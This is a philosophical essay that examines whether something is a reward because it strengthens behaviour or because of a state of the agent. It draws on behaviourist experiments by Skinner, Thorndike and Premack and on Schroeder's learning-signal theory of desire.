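# What makes something a reward: strengthening behaviour or being made a reward by the agent

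## The question and the two main answers

In psychology, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, a reward is an event or state of affairs that is rewarding for a particular agent, such as food for a hungry rat, praise for a pupil, or a win for a football fan. Researchers agree fairly well on what rewards usually do, but disagree about what makes something a reward. Consider an example adapted from Tan's *Can machines have desires?* A child helps to clean the classroom, the teacher gives her a gold star, and from then on she cleans more often. The star might be a reward because her cleaning increased, or because of how she is disposed towards gold stars: she enjoys them, wants them, or has a brain that responds to them in a certain way.

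According to the strengthening account, the star is a reward because it has the power to strengthen the behaviour it follows. According to the agent-based account, some state of the child makes the star a reward, and the extra cleaning is only a common result. An agent-based theorist can therefore explain the extra cleaning by saying that the star was a reward for the child. A strengthening theorist needs a different explanation, because on that view being a reward just means having the power to produce extra cleaning. In most classrooms this makes no practical difference, because the liking, the wanting and the cleaning occur together, but the accounts disagree about cases where they don't.

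### The basic terms

Strengthening is an increase in an agent's disposition to repeat, in similar circumstances, the behaviour that came before an event. A disposition concerns what an agent would do given the occasion, so an agent can have one without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and is unwilling to go shopping. She is still disposed to get one, and would if it were less trouble. Similarly, the child's disposition to clean can be stronger on a day when there is nothing to clean.

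A reinforcer is an event that strengthens the behaviour it follows. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner took this to be the meaning of the word: "Reinforcers always strengthen behavior," he wrote in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *A Brief Survey of Operant Behavior* (2014). Athabasca University's *Concept Definition* of positive reinforcement, which is used for teaching, also requires that the consequence depend on the behaviour and that the behaviour become more likely only because of this dependence. If a child gets a star for cleaning but cleans more because the teacher has started nagging, the star has not reinforced the cleaning. Some of Skinner's own results suggest that this dependence isn't necessary. In a 1948 experiment that Tan describes, caged pigeons received food at regular intervals whatever they did. They came to repeat what they had happened to be doing just before the food arrived.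 One kept walking around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into a corner. The food strengthened these behaviours just by following them.

Skinner's definition of a reinforcer does not imply that rewards are reinforcers, or that reinforcers are rewards. Skinner himself kept the words apart. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 2* (2020), he wrote, "People are rewarded, but behavior is reinforced," and complained that people miss the strengthening effect when they call reinforcers rewards. He was less strict when giving practical advice. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 46* (2024), he wrote that to teach an animal you need something it wants, such as food, which serves as a reward or, in the term he thought safer, a reinforcement. Here the trainer finds the reinforcer by asking what the animal wants. The strengthening account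 goes beyond Skinner's definition, because it claims that being a reward consists in the power to strengthen behaviour. That claim is a theory and needs an argument, whereas reinforcers strengthen behaviour by definition.

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. If the child wants the star only because it shows that the teacher approves of her, she intrinsically desires the approval, not the star. It also helps to distinguish rewards from what happens in the brain when they arrive. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, separates the reward object in the world (his example is the Detroit Lions, an American football team) from the reward signals in the fan's head. Both accounts set out to define the thing in the world, such as the win or the star.

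### Essential features and usual effects

Rewards strengthen behaviour, give pleasure and set off learning, and a theory of reward has to say which of these, if any, something must do to be a reward. Theories of desire work the same way. Someone who desires tea tends to make some, enjoy the thought of it and keep thinking about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a typical theory of desire identifies desire with one of these tendencies and treats the others as associated effects.

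Tan's method for choosing comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Gold is yellow and behaves in characteristic ways in chemical reactions, but its atomic structure makes it gold and explains these other features. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Most people who consider the case judge that the liquid isn't water. By analogy, Tan argues, the essential feature of a reward is whichever one gives the deepest explanation of the others.

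This assumes that "reward" is a word like "gold", but it might be more like "poison". Arsenic and snake venom have little in common chemically, and they count as poisons because of what they do to the creature that takes them. A strengthening theorist can say the same of gold stars and food pellets. If so, it is a mistake to look for a hidden nature behind the strengthening. Much of the dispute is about which comparison is better, and the chemistry examples can't settle that.

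To show by counterexample that strengthening is not necessary for reward, a critic needs something that is a reward for an agent but lacks the power to strengthen that agent's behaviour. A reward that merely happened not to strengthen any behaviour isn't enough. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015), the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz notes that a laboratory animal must act to learn by acting, but if it never makes the response, the reward "remains a reward".

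To show that strengthening is not sufficient for reward, a critic needs a case of something that strengthens behaviour in the right way but is not a reward for the agent. The difficulty is ruling out a reward that nobody has noticed. A case from the related debate over desire shows how philosophers do this. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recounts Warren Quinn's story of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for wanting to. It seems wrong to say that he desires the radios to be on. If so, a disposition to act is not sufficient for desire. The story works because Quinn stipulates away everything else that might have made the disposition a desire. A counterexample about reward must likewise rule out everything else that might make its object a reward for the agent.

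### Two questions under one pair of labels

Philosophers often call the strengthening account "causal" and the agent-based account "constitutive". These labels are useful, but they conflate two questions that have separate answers.

One question is which role makes something a reward. The candidates are strengthening behaviour, giving pleasure, producing a learning signal (an internal signal that strengthens or weakens the link between one mental state and the next) and fulfilling a goal. Psychologists don't usually choose among them. Macmillan's textbook chapter *6.2 Reward Mechanisms of the Brain* gives "reward" three partly separable meanings: something we like, something we want and something that acts as a reinforcer. Schultz (2015), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward*, also names three functions (learning, approach and choice, and emotion) and concedes that they don't always occur together.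 He counts maternal care as a reward even though getting up repeatedly at night for a crying baby is neither pleasant nor good for the parent's bodily balance.

The other question is whether something is a reward because of its effects or because of a state of the agent. This is a separate question because it arises for pleasure as well as for strengthening. Someone could hold that the star was a reward because it caused a burst of pleasure at three o'clock, or because the child is disposed to enjoy stars, which is true of her even when she is asleep. Strengthening can likewise be treated as an effect or as a disposition. The first disposition Tan lists for an agent who takes something as a reward is that the thing would strengthen whatever behaviour it followed. And the theory that Tan later defends as constitutive defines reward by the production of a learning signal, which is an effect.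 So the word "causal" does not separate the two sides.

On the strengthening account, the defining role of a reward is to strengthen behaviour, and a thing has that role because of what it does, or can do, to behaviour. The other three accounts are versions of the agent-based account. On the pleasure account, the role is to be enjoyed, and a thing has it because the agent is disposed to enjoy that thing. On the learning-signal account, the role is to produce a positive learning signal, and a thing has it because the agent is organised so that representing the thing tends to produce one. On the goal-based account, the role is to fulfil a goal, and a thing has it because the agent wants something for its own sake. In all three, the agent constitutes the thing as a reward, which means only that the agent is in whatever state makes it a reward for that agent, whether or not any decision or judgement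 is involved.

Both the strengthening account and the agent-based account can accept that rewards are relative to agents. If a star strengthens one child's cleaning but leaves her brother's unchanged, the strengthening account says that it is a reward for her and not for him. Tan is therefore too quick to infer that, because whether something is a reward depends on whose reward it is, it must depend on the agent's positive stance towards it. The agent-based theorist still has to show that some state of the agent determines whether something is a reward, and that this state is something other than a readiness to have their behaviour strengthened.

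Scientists' definitions don't settle the question either, because they support both answers. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe reward as the positive value that a creature "ascribes" to an object, an act or an internal state, and add that this value shifts with the animal's condition and experience, which sounds agent-based. Schultz's 2015 review defines rewards by the behavioural reactions they induce and says that anything that makes an individual come back for more is a reward, which sounds like the strengthening account. But a few pages later he writes that only the subjective value of a thing constitutes what we understand as a reward. This tension doesn't matter in experiments, because researchers measure an animal's values by watching what it chooses.

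The question is still open among people who work with formal theories of learning. UMass Amherst's First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium, held in May 2026, listed the interpretation of "reward" among its foundational questions. In a talk there, *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argued that theorists expect reward to fill two roles. It must be simple enough to serve as an inborn signal that drives learning, and also be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. Food fits the first role well and a child's flourishing fits the second, but it is hard to find one thing that fits both.

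### Everyday rewards and technical ones

The word "reward" has an everyday sense that none of these accounts tries to capture. The American Heritage Dictionary, as Wordnik reproduces it, first defines a reward as a consequence that comes to someone "as a result of worthy or unworthy behavior", then as money for returning a lost article or catching a criminal, and only later as positive reinforcement, the psychological sense. Everyday rewards are typically things people have earned. The gold star fits both the everyday and the psychological sense, which makes it a slightly misleading example. If the star had drifted off a noticeboard onto the child's desk while she was tidying, it might have strengthened her tidying just as well, even though nobody gave it to her for anything. Conversely, a medal awarded to a dead soldier honours what he did but cannot strengthen his behaviour.

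Leonard Katz used this difference to criticise the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the main source of the learning-signal account. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Katz observed that Schroeder mostly uses "reward" for a cause of reinforcement, a sense that the Oxford English Dictionary does not record before twentieth-century behaviourism. But Schroeder also holds that people already understood reinforcement through common sense, including that it works automatically, without foresight or awareness. Katz disagrees, because he thinks the ordinary concept of reward applies only when someone deserves the reward or has at least consciously worked towards a goal. He also says people ordinarily think that rewards change later behaviour only by leading people to expect more of them.

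The distinction matters because an argument about desire depends on it. As Katz reconstructs it, Schroeder's argument has two premises: the theory of reinforcement learning reveals the nature of reward, and to be rewarded is to be given something one desires. Schroeder concludes that the theory also reveals the nature of desire. The first premise is plausible in the technical sense of "reward", and the second in the everyday sense. If these senses differ, the conclusion doesn't follow. A further assumption, that ordinary words can name natural kinds whose real nature science has yet to discover, makes the inference look safer than it is.

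Tan's argument has the same weak point. In Tan's example, Yuko wants to reward her girlfriend for getting into graduate school and buys tickets to hike the Inca trail, but her girlfriend secretly dreads the heat. Tan says Yuko has failed to reward her, and concludes that being a reward and being desired go together. They may, but the tickets are a present for an achievement, which is the sense of "reward" that Katz wants to keep out of the theory.

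Katz's account of the ordinary concept is rather narrow. People call a walk rewarding when all it gave them was a view, and no one supposes that they deserved the view. His complaint still counts against arguing from the ordinary meaning of "reward", but it doesn't affect Schroeder's evidence from neuroscience, which concerns a brain system that drives learning and also influences action and pleasure. In later work, Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly explicitly use "reward" in a technical sense, for what "triggers a specific sort of learning", in the words that Pober quotes. Pober notes that a reward in this sense requires no effort. He adds, citing Schroeder, that nobody can fail to notice receiving one. This is hard to reconcile with Katz's report that Schroeder, in the same pages, treats reinforcement as often unconscious. Katz's reading fits better with a theory on which learning runs automatically.

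### What hangs on the answer

Arpaly and Schroeder define desire in terms of reward: to have an intrinsic desire that something be the case is to constitute it as a reward. If they are right, who or what can have desires depends on what reward is. Combined with the pleasure account, their definition implies that a creature that cannot feel has no desires. On the learning-signal account, a creature that can neither feel nor move could still have desires, provided it can represent things and learn from them in the right way. Such a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to do anything about them, a result that many readers will probably find outlandish, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tan welcomes it and concludes that some computer programs can plausibly have desires. Combining the definition with the goal-based account would be circular,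 because that account already explains reward by what the agent wants.

The definition also affects who can be blamed. According to Pober, Arpaly and Schroeder think that people are responsible for what they do out of their intrinsic desires. They argue that addiction can lessen responsibility because it distorts the brain's predictions of how rewarding a drug will be without changing the addict's desires. Pober instead identifies desires with those predictions. If that is right, addiction does distort the addict's desires, and this argument for leniency no longer works.

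The question also matters for welfare. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) sets out the desire-satisfaction theory, on which something is good for someone to the extent that they desire it. A philosopher who accepts both this theory and Arpaly and Schroeder's definition of desire needs an account of reward before saying whether things can go well or badly for an animal that learns but may feel nothing.

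## Reward as whatever strengthens behaviour

The strengthening account applies easily to an animal that learns but may feel nothing. If food makes the animal more likely to repeat what it did just before the food arrived, then food is a reward for it, and we don't need to know whether it enjoys eating. The account grew out of animal experiments in the 1890s, although the psychologist who ran them didn't quite hold it.

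### From the law of effect to Skinner's definition

Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by clawing at a wire loop or similar catch, and timed their escapes. Staddon's textbook chapter *Reward and Punishment* describes how a cat would scratch the walls, mew and paw at the door until it happened to work the latch. Over repeated trials, the useless acts dropped out and the escape times fell, though unevenly. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), Thorndike drew the law of effect from results like these. According to this law, when satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation, other things being equal, and is more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection in the same way.

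The other things that had to be equal included how soon the satisfaction came. Thorndike thought a cat would learn quickly if turning a button opened the door after one second, but would almost certainly never learn if the door took five hundred seconds to open.

Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to "attain and preserve", not as whatever strengthens a response. His law therefore connects what the animal seeks and keeps with what it learns to repeat, and an observer can identify each separately. On this view, escaping strengthened the clawing because it satisfied the cat, and an agent-based theorist could agree.

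Skinner dropped satisfaction from the definition and defined reinforcers by their strengthening effect alone. He wrote in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that the only way to find out whether an event is reinforcing is to test it. An experimenter counts how often the organism makes some response, arranges for the event to follow that response, and counts again. If the organism now responds more often, the event is reinforcing for that organism under those conditions. By this test, removing something, such as a loud noise, can be reinforcing, and so can giving food.

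The strengthening account applies the same idea to reward. On this account, an event is a reward for an agent in given conditions if and only if it can strengthen the agent's preceding behaviour in those conditions, and this power makes it a reward. The second claim is needed because an agent-based theorist could accept the first. They might hold that some state of the agent makes things rewards, and that because of this state all rewards, and nothing else, strengthen behaviour.

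An advantage of this account is that anyone can carry out Skinner's test, on a pigeon as easily as on a person. A definition in terms of pleasure is harder to apply to animals, and it also has trouble with people whose motives are unconscious, as Meehl (1950) pointed out in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*. Skinner thought people's own reports of what rewards them had some value, but that a person may never notice which consequences are keeping a habit going. He suggested showing people an assortment of pictures and timing how long they looked at each.

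Strengthening theorists also don't have to say what all rewards have in common, which psychologists had tried to do with little success. Staddon describes attempts to trace every reward to hunger, thirst or sex. But rats also explored new places and pressed a lever again after it had given them a weak shock, which didn't seem to fit. Some theorists added new drives, such as curiosity, and others tried to derive exploration from the original three, but they never agreed on a list. A strengthening theorist can count anything that strengthens behaviour as a reward. Meehl mentions preliminary experiments by Wilse Webb in which the click of an empty food dispenser strengthened an animal's behaviour, though the animal had never had a chance to associate the click with food. A strengthening theorist can call the click a reward without asking whether the animal liked it, as someone who holds the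 pleasure account must.

### The circularity objection

If a reward is defined as whatever strengthens behaviour, "rewards strengthen behaviour" seems to mean only that whatever strengthens behaviour strengthens behaviour. The psychologist Leo Postman raised this difficulty for the law of effect in 1947. In a passage that Meehl quotes, Postman said a critic could reword the law as "The animal does what it does because it does it", though he admitted this was probably not entirely fair.

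Skinner accepted part of the circularity objection. In *Science and Human Behavior* he says that classifying events by their effects isn't circular, but that it would be circular to add that an event strengthens a response because it is reinforcing. This is a serious concession for a theory of reward. On Skinner's view, a teacher would be arguing in a circle if she said that a child cleaned more because the gold star was a reward, even though she seems to be giving an explanation.

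Meehl thought it need not be circular to define a reward as whatever strengthens behaviour and then use the reward to explain the strengthening. He imagined a Martian scientist who has never had a need or a satisfaction, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after a while it nearly always turns right. Turning right has six consequences that turning left doesn't. The rat ends up nearer a green wall, with its body twisted to the right, in a box with knots in the wood, closer to the North Pole, closer to a dynamo across the campus, and in front of a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns, and only if it hasn't eaten recently.

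The Martian knows that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in hungry rats. He finds that they also strengthen lever pressing, chain pulling and marble rolling, and infers that they will strengthen any response a rat can learn. After finding the same pattern with water and other things, he concludes that whatever strengthens one learnable response will strengthen all of them. Meehl called this the Weak Law of Effect. It isn't true by definition, because he defined a reinforcer as something that strengthens at least one learnable response, and such a thing might not strengthen the others. He distinguished it from the Strong Law of Effect, under which all learned strengthening requires a reinforcer of this general kind. Psychologists still disagreed about the Strong Law at the time, but the strengthening account of reward doesn't depend on it.

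Given the Weak Law, the teacher's explanation can be tested. If the star was a reward, it should also work for spelling or for sitting still, and it might not. Meehl drew a comparison with the word "force". Even if a force is defined as whatever accelerates a mass, physicists still have to discover where forces occur, as they did when they found that a wire carrying a current exerts one on a compass needle.

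The reply answers the charge of triviality, but it leaves the explanation shallow. Meehl likened it to explaining a patient's symptoms by an infection with the tuberculosis bacillus before anyone knows the intermediate steps. But a doctor can see the bacillus under a microscope, apart from any symptoms. A reinforcer that we know only by its strengthening effects is more like a pill that we know only as a sleeping pill. Saying that someone fell asleep because she took a sleeping pill is informative, since she might just have been tired, but it doesn't explain how the pill works. Meehl allowed that an animal's needs might be causally more basic, even though we learn about them from what strengthens its behaviour. Agent-based theorists want to describe that more basic level. If the essential feature of reward is the one that best explains the others, as Tan holds, then a strengthening theorist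 who has avoided circularity still has to show that nothing more basic makes something a reward.

There are also apparent exceptions to the Weak Law. Meehl thought it would be next to impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, with food as the reinforcer. He explained such failures by opposing factors (here, the cat's strong tendency to eat the liver), much as physicists explain a stationary object by forces that cancel out. This is reasonable when an experimenter can identify the opposing factor independently. But if any failure can be blamed on an opposing factor that nobody has found, the Weak Law can't be false and the reasoning is circular again.

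### Premack and response deprivation

The Weak Law turned out to be false. In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, Premack (1959) treated reinforcers as activities, such as eating, rather than things, such as food. He proposed that one activity will reinforce another if and only if the animal does the first at a higher rate when both are freely available. Eating reinforces lever pressing because a hungry rat eats more readily than it presses levers. It should therefore be possible to reinforce eating with an activity the animal would rather do.

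Premack tested this on 33 first-grade children, using a pinball machine and a dispenser of chocolates. In a first session they could play and eat as they liked, and 61% played more than they ate. A few days later he made some of these players eat a piece of candy before each turn at pinball. They ate an average of 25.5 more pieces than in the first session, compared with 5 more for players whose pinball stayed free. One child who ate 81 extra pieces inflated the average, but the medians, 19 and 4, also differ. Among the children who had eaten more than they played, having to play for candy raised the number of plays by 9.4, compared with 2 when the candy stayed free. So pinball reinforced eating in some children, and candy reinforced pinball in others.

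Premack also gave a monkey a lever and a small hinged door. When both were freely available, the monkey pressed the lever about 50 times a session and opened the door about 100 times. When it had to press the lever to unlock the door, its presses rose to about 120. When it had to open the door to unlock the lever, it opened the door only about 80 times. *Reward and Punishment versus Freedom* describes later work with four monkeys, for whom the door was most popular, followed by the lever and then a crank. Access to the lever reinforced turning the crank but not opening the door. This contradicts Meehl's Weak Law, since the monkeys could learn to open the door more often for other things. Premack concluded that the question "Is this response a reward?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify for which other response.

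William Timberlake and James Allison proposed a different rule in 1974. On their view what matters is whether the arrangement would leave the animal with less of an activity than it would freely choose, and the activity need not be the more popular of the two. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, state the rule as a formula. Suppose an animal must do an amount I of one activity to earn an amount C of another, and that when both are free it does the amounts O<sub>I</sub> and O<sub>C</sub>. The second activity will reinforce the first when

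I / C > O<sub>I</sub> / O<sub>C</sub>.

If the animal did only its usual amount of the required activity, it would get to do less than its usual amount of the other.

Suppose a rat with free access to a wheel and a water spout runs for 12 minutes of an hour and drinks for 4. The experimenter then locks the wheel and requires one minute of drinking for each minute of running. I/C is 1 and O<sub>I</sub>/O<sub>C</sub> is 4/12. The rat's usual 4 minutes of drinking would earn only 4 minutes of running, 8 fewer than it would choose, so it should drink more. Running reinforces drinking, as Premack would also have predicted.

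Now the experimenter frees the wheel and makes the rat run for 6 minutes to earn each minute of drinking. I/C is 6 and O<sub>I</sub>/O<sub>C</sub> is 12/4, or 3. The usual 12 minutes of running would earn 2 minutes of drinking, half of what the rat would choose, so it should run more. Drinking now reinforces running, which is impossible under Premack's rule because the rat still runs more than it drinks when left to itself. If each minute of drinking required 3 minutes of running, the two ratios would be equal and drinking should have no effect on running. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report that Premack himself found no effect when a schedule kept running and drinking in the proportion the rats freely chose.

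The evidence favours the later rule. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a study by Konarski and his colleagues in which schoolchildren coloured far more than they did arithmetic when they could do either. When the researchers restricted the arithmetic enough, the children did extra colouring to get access to it.

### The agent's state

Premack could switch which activity rewarded the other, running or drinking, by making the rat thirsty. This seems to concede something to the agent-based account, because what counts as a reward then depends on the rat's state. In *Coal Is Not Black, Snow Is Not White, Food Is Not a Reinforcer* (2017), Peter Killeen and Kenneth Jacobs similarly argued to their fellow behaviour analysts that food has no reinforcing power of its own. They held that whether food reinforces behaviour depends on how well the actions it makes possible suit the animal's present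 state, including its motivation and dispositions.

A strengthening theorist can accept all this. Thirst may be what gives water its power to strengthen a rat's behaviour, while being a reward consists in having that power. Similarly, sugar dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, but being soluble just means being able to dissolve. The theorist has to give up the idea that rewards are a fixed list of things, but the account never needed it. The agent-based theorist will answer that thirst also explains why the rat seeks water, drinks it eagerly and perhaps enjoys it, so strengthening is one result among several. This is a good argument if the question is which feature explains the most, but it has no force if "reward" is a word like "poison", which we apply to things because of their effect, whatever causes that effect.

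The response-deprivation rule is a bigger problem for the strengthening account than thirst is. In the invented example, water strengthens running when the rat must run 6 minutes for each minute of drinking, but not when it must run only 3. The rat likes and wants water equally at the start of both sessions. It is natural to say that water was a reward in both, and that the lower requirement gave the rat no reason to run more. A strengthening theorist who goes by what the water does in each session has to say that water stopped being a reward when the rat could get it with less running.

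It would be better to say that water was a reward even when it required less running, because it would have strengthened running if more had been required. But by the same rule, almost anything an animal does freely would count as a reward, since it will reinforce something else if an experimenter restricts it enough. That may be acceptable for the arithmetic, since children who do a few sums unprompted presumably get something out of them. It is less plausible for a man who jiggles his leg without noticing, even if he would do some small task to be allowed to continue.

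### Doubts about strengthening

Skinner held that a reinforcer works simply by coming after a response. His best-known evidence is *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (Skinner, 1948), an experiment with pigeons fed by a clock. He kept the birds at 75% of their well-fed weight and let them eat from a hopper for five seconds, typically every fifteen seconds. Six of the eight developed movements so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting them. One bird tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner argued that food accidentally strengthened the movement it followed, which made the bird more likely to be repeating that movement when food next came. One bird learned to hop from side to side, and after the food stopped it hopped more than 10,000 times before it mostly stopped hopping. Skinner compared such habits to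 the rituals of card players who want to change their luck.

If Skinner was right, this is strengthening in its simplest form, because the act has no real link to the food and the bird has nothing to understand. But when Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment, they saw many activities that food did not closely follow, including some that appeared just after one feeding and stopped before the next. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) identify stimulus substitution as the main rival to Skinner's explanation. This is roughly the idea that signals of food come to produce the behaviour that food produces. Skinner stood by his result. "I am quite sure of my original observation," he wrote in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, adding that he had often repeated it in lectures. His critics can accept the observation, since pigeons do develop odd routines when fed at timed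 intervals, but they deny that food produced the routines by strengthening whatever came before it.

Baum (2012), in *Rethinking Reinforcement*, proposes abandoning the idea of strengthening altogether. He points out that if a pizza arrives while he is watching television, he doesn't become more inclined to watch television. He replaces reinforcement with three concepts. Allocation is how an animal divides its time among activities, so more of one means less of another. Induction is the tendency of events that matter for survival and reproduction, such as food or injury, to bring on related activities. For example, food makes pigeons peck, and shock makes rats aggressive. A contingency is a dependence of such an event on an activity, as when a rat is likely to get food if it presses a lever and unlikely to if it doesn't. When food depends on pressing, pressing becomes a food-related activity,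 and food then brings it on just as it brings on pecking in pigeons.

Baum relies partly on a 1958 study in which Reid trained rats and pigeons to respond for food, then withheld the food until they stopped. On the third day of withholding it, he gave them a single free piece, and they immediately began responding again. If food strengthened whatever preceded it, the free piece should have strengthened what the animals were doing when it came, which was no longer the old response. It acted more like a signal that responding was worthwhile. Baum reads Skinner's own record of the hopping pigeon in the same way. When Skinner restarted the clock, the bird hopped after it was fed, but it had not hopped just before the first feeding, and possibly not before the second.

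Other behaviour analysts have challenged the idea that responses have a strength at all. In *On the "Strength" of Behavior* (2020), Carsta Simon, João Lucas Bernardy and Sarah Cowie argued that the idea is superfluous because relations between behaviour and environment already provide the explanation, and that it is a mistake to treat an unobservable strength as a cause.

These criticisms weaken the strengthening account of reward less than they seem to. The account requires only that a disposition increase, by whatever mechanism. Baum agrees that rats press a lever more when food depends on pressing. He rejects the explanation that food stamps in the response just before it, but grants that no experiment could decide between his general framework and the older one. A strengthening theorist can therefore define a reward as whatever increases a behaviour when it depends on that behaviour,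 and leave the mechanism open. The account then explains less, however. If Baum is right, food affects what a rat does because rats descend from animals for which food mattered, and the extra pressing is one consequence of that.

### Always, usually, or only in a creature that can act

The account faces different objections depending on how strong a claim it makes. On the strongest version, a reward strengthens behaviour every time it occurs. Skinner accepted this for reinforcers, writing in a passage Baum quotes that a reinforcer "always reinforces something, since it necessarily coincides with some behavior". This claim is very probably false. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report that when thirsty rats repeatedly happened to drink after running, they ran no more than before. Learning theories based on prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, also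 imply that a fully expected reward strengthens nothing further.

A more cautious version holds that rewards tend to strengthen behaviour. Thorndike's "other things being equal" and Meehl's appeal to opposing factors both weaken the claim in this way. Chance pairings and expected rewards don't refute a tendency, just as wet matches don't refute the claim that matches tend to light when struck. But like Meehl's account, this version needs a way to specify which conditions stop a reward from strengthening behaviour, other than listing the cases where it failed. The response-deprivation rule is a good example, since an experimenter can use it to work out beforehand when drinking will have no effect on running.

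Even this version applies only to creatures that behave. A completely paralysed patient who still enjoys music has no overt behaviour for the music to strengthen, and philosophers have imagined creatures that could never act, such as Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers. To cover these cases, the account can define a reward as whatever would strengthen a creature's behaviour if the creature could act. This version is the hardest to refute, because no failure to strengthen actual behaviour counts against it.

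The version that asks what would happen if the creature could act is also the closest to the agent-based account. If someone turned a stone into the right sort of child, it would clean classrooms for gold stars, but gold stars are not rewards for stones. So when we imagine the creature acting, we have to hold something about it fixed. For the paralysed patient, this could be her enjoyment of the music, her desire to hear it, or the part of her brain that learns from it. Agent-based theorists define reward by these same states. The strengthening theorist can insist on holding fixed only whatever would drive the strengthening, but in a creature that has never behaved, that is an inner state that has not yet affected behaviour, so Skinner's test can't detect it.

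### Rewards as things animals work for

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) defines a reward as "anything for which an animal (which includes humans) will work". This definition is as practical as Skinner's, but it is based on what an animal will do to get something rather than on whether getting it strengthens the behaviour that came before. Rolls also treats rewards as reinforcers, which he defines roughly as Skinner does, as stimuli that change the probability of an action when the stimuli depend on that action. In most experiments the definitions apply to the same things, because a rat that presses a lever more when pressing brings food is also working for food.

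Defining reward as whatever strengthens behaviour and defining it as whatever an animal will work for can give different answers when the behaviour is a habit. Rolls describes experiments in which an animal is allowed to eat its fill of a food outside the task. Early in training, the animal then does nothing in the task to get that food. After long training, the usual cue still triggers the response when the animal sees it. The food strengthened the response in the past, but the animal is now responding out of habit rather than working for the food. By the second definition, the food has stopped being a reward for now. An observer who measured only the strength of the response would miss this change, and someone using the first definition would have to test whether the food can still strengthen new behaviour.

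New rewards pose the opposite problem. A rat that has never tasted sugar can't work for it, yet the first taste may well strengthen whatever the rat did to get it. Rolls could reply that the rat would work for sugar once it knew about it, but this relies on the same kind of hypothetical needed to cover the paralysed patient.

Working for something is close to Thorndike's test of satisfaction, which is whether an animal does things to attain and preserve a state of affairs. On either test, experiments could refute the claim that "rewards strengthen behaviour", so Postman's complaint doesn't apply. But if working for food means pressing a lever in order to get it, then the food is the animal's goal, and the definition is closer to the goal-based account. Rolls makes the same distinction when he defines emotion, tying it to rewards and punishers that control behaviour as goals and excluding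 responses that have become habits.

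## Reward as what the agent's learning system treats as one

Skinner and Rolls identify rewards by what an animal does. Agent-based theorists begin with the fact that the same gift can reward one person and not another. In Tan's example, tickets for the Inca trail fail to reward Yuko's girlfriend, who dreads the heat, though they would delight someone who loves the outdoors. In *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, Vlaovic (2006) describes people who try to reward Sam by letting her drive a luxury SUV for a year for free. They don't know that she wants her country to depend less on foreign oil and sees such cars as part of the problem. Vlaovic thinks it is common sense that they haven't rewarded her. According to Timothy Schroeder, whose theory Vlaovic adopts, people often make this mistake because they give others what they would like themselves.

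On the agent-based account, the trip is a reward for the outdoors lover because she constitutes it as one, and it isn't a reward for Yuko's girlfriend because she doesn't. This doesn't yet explain why the trip is a reward for only one of them, because constituting something as a reward just means being in whatever state makes it a reward for oneself. A strengthening theorist can agree that some difference between the two women matters, and add that it lies in whose behaviour the trip would strengthen. Tan speaks of taking "a positive stance" towards the trip, but this is too vague. Enjoying the thought of a trip, wanting to go and judging it worthwhile are all positive stances, and a person can take one without the others, so an agent-based theorist has to say which state makes the trip a reward.

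### A state of the learning system

On the learning-signal account, a state of the agent's learning system makes something a reward. The idea goes back to Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske held that an agent's desires determine which states of affairs will drive its reward-based learning, but he did not give a complete theory of desire. Thirst, for example, determines whether a rat will learn from receiving water.

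Schroeder, who wrote his dissertation under Dretske, turned this connection into a definition. In *Three Faces of Desire*, as Vlaovic quotes it, an event is a reward for an organism if representations of it tend to contribute to a reinforcement signal of the kind that computational theories of reinforcement learning describe. Schroeder builds on this to define intrinsically desiring something as constituting it as a reward. *In Praise of Desire* (2014), by Arpaly and Schroeder, keeps this theory and uses it to explain what makes people praiseworthy or virtuous. In their version, when someone intrinsically desires a state of affairs P, representing P "directly" makes their reward system more likely to produce a positive learning signal.

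Pober attributes the statement that a reward "triggers a specific sort of learning" to page 61 of the 2014 book, but it probably comes from page 61 of *Three Faces of Desire*. Pober goes on to discuss the statement as Schroeder's own, and Leonard Katz's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites pages 61 and 62 of the earlier book for Schroeder's remarks on the essence of reward. If so, Schroeder held this view from the start.

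The definition concerns what representations of P would do if they occurred. In one of Vlaovic's examples, Ali wants his wife to become Prime Minister of Canada. He still wants this when deeply asleep and representing nothing about her, because his brain is organised so that learning of her victory would help to produce a signal. Pober compares the state to a light bulb with a switch, since the parts are connected even when nobody is pressing the switch. For the same reason, a football team's win can be a reward for a fan who hasn't yet heard the score.

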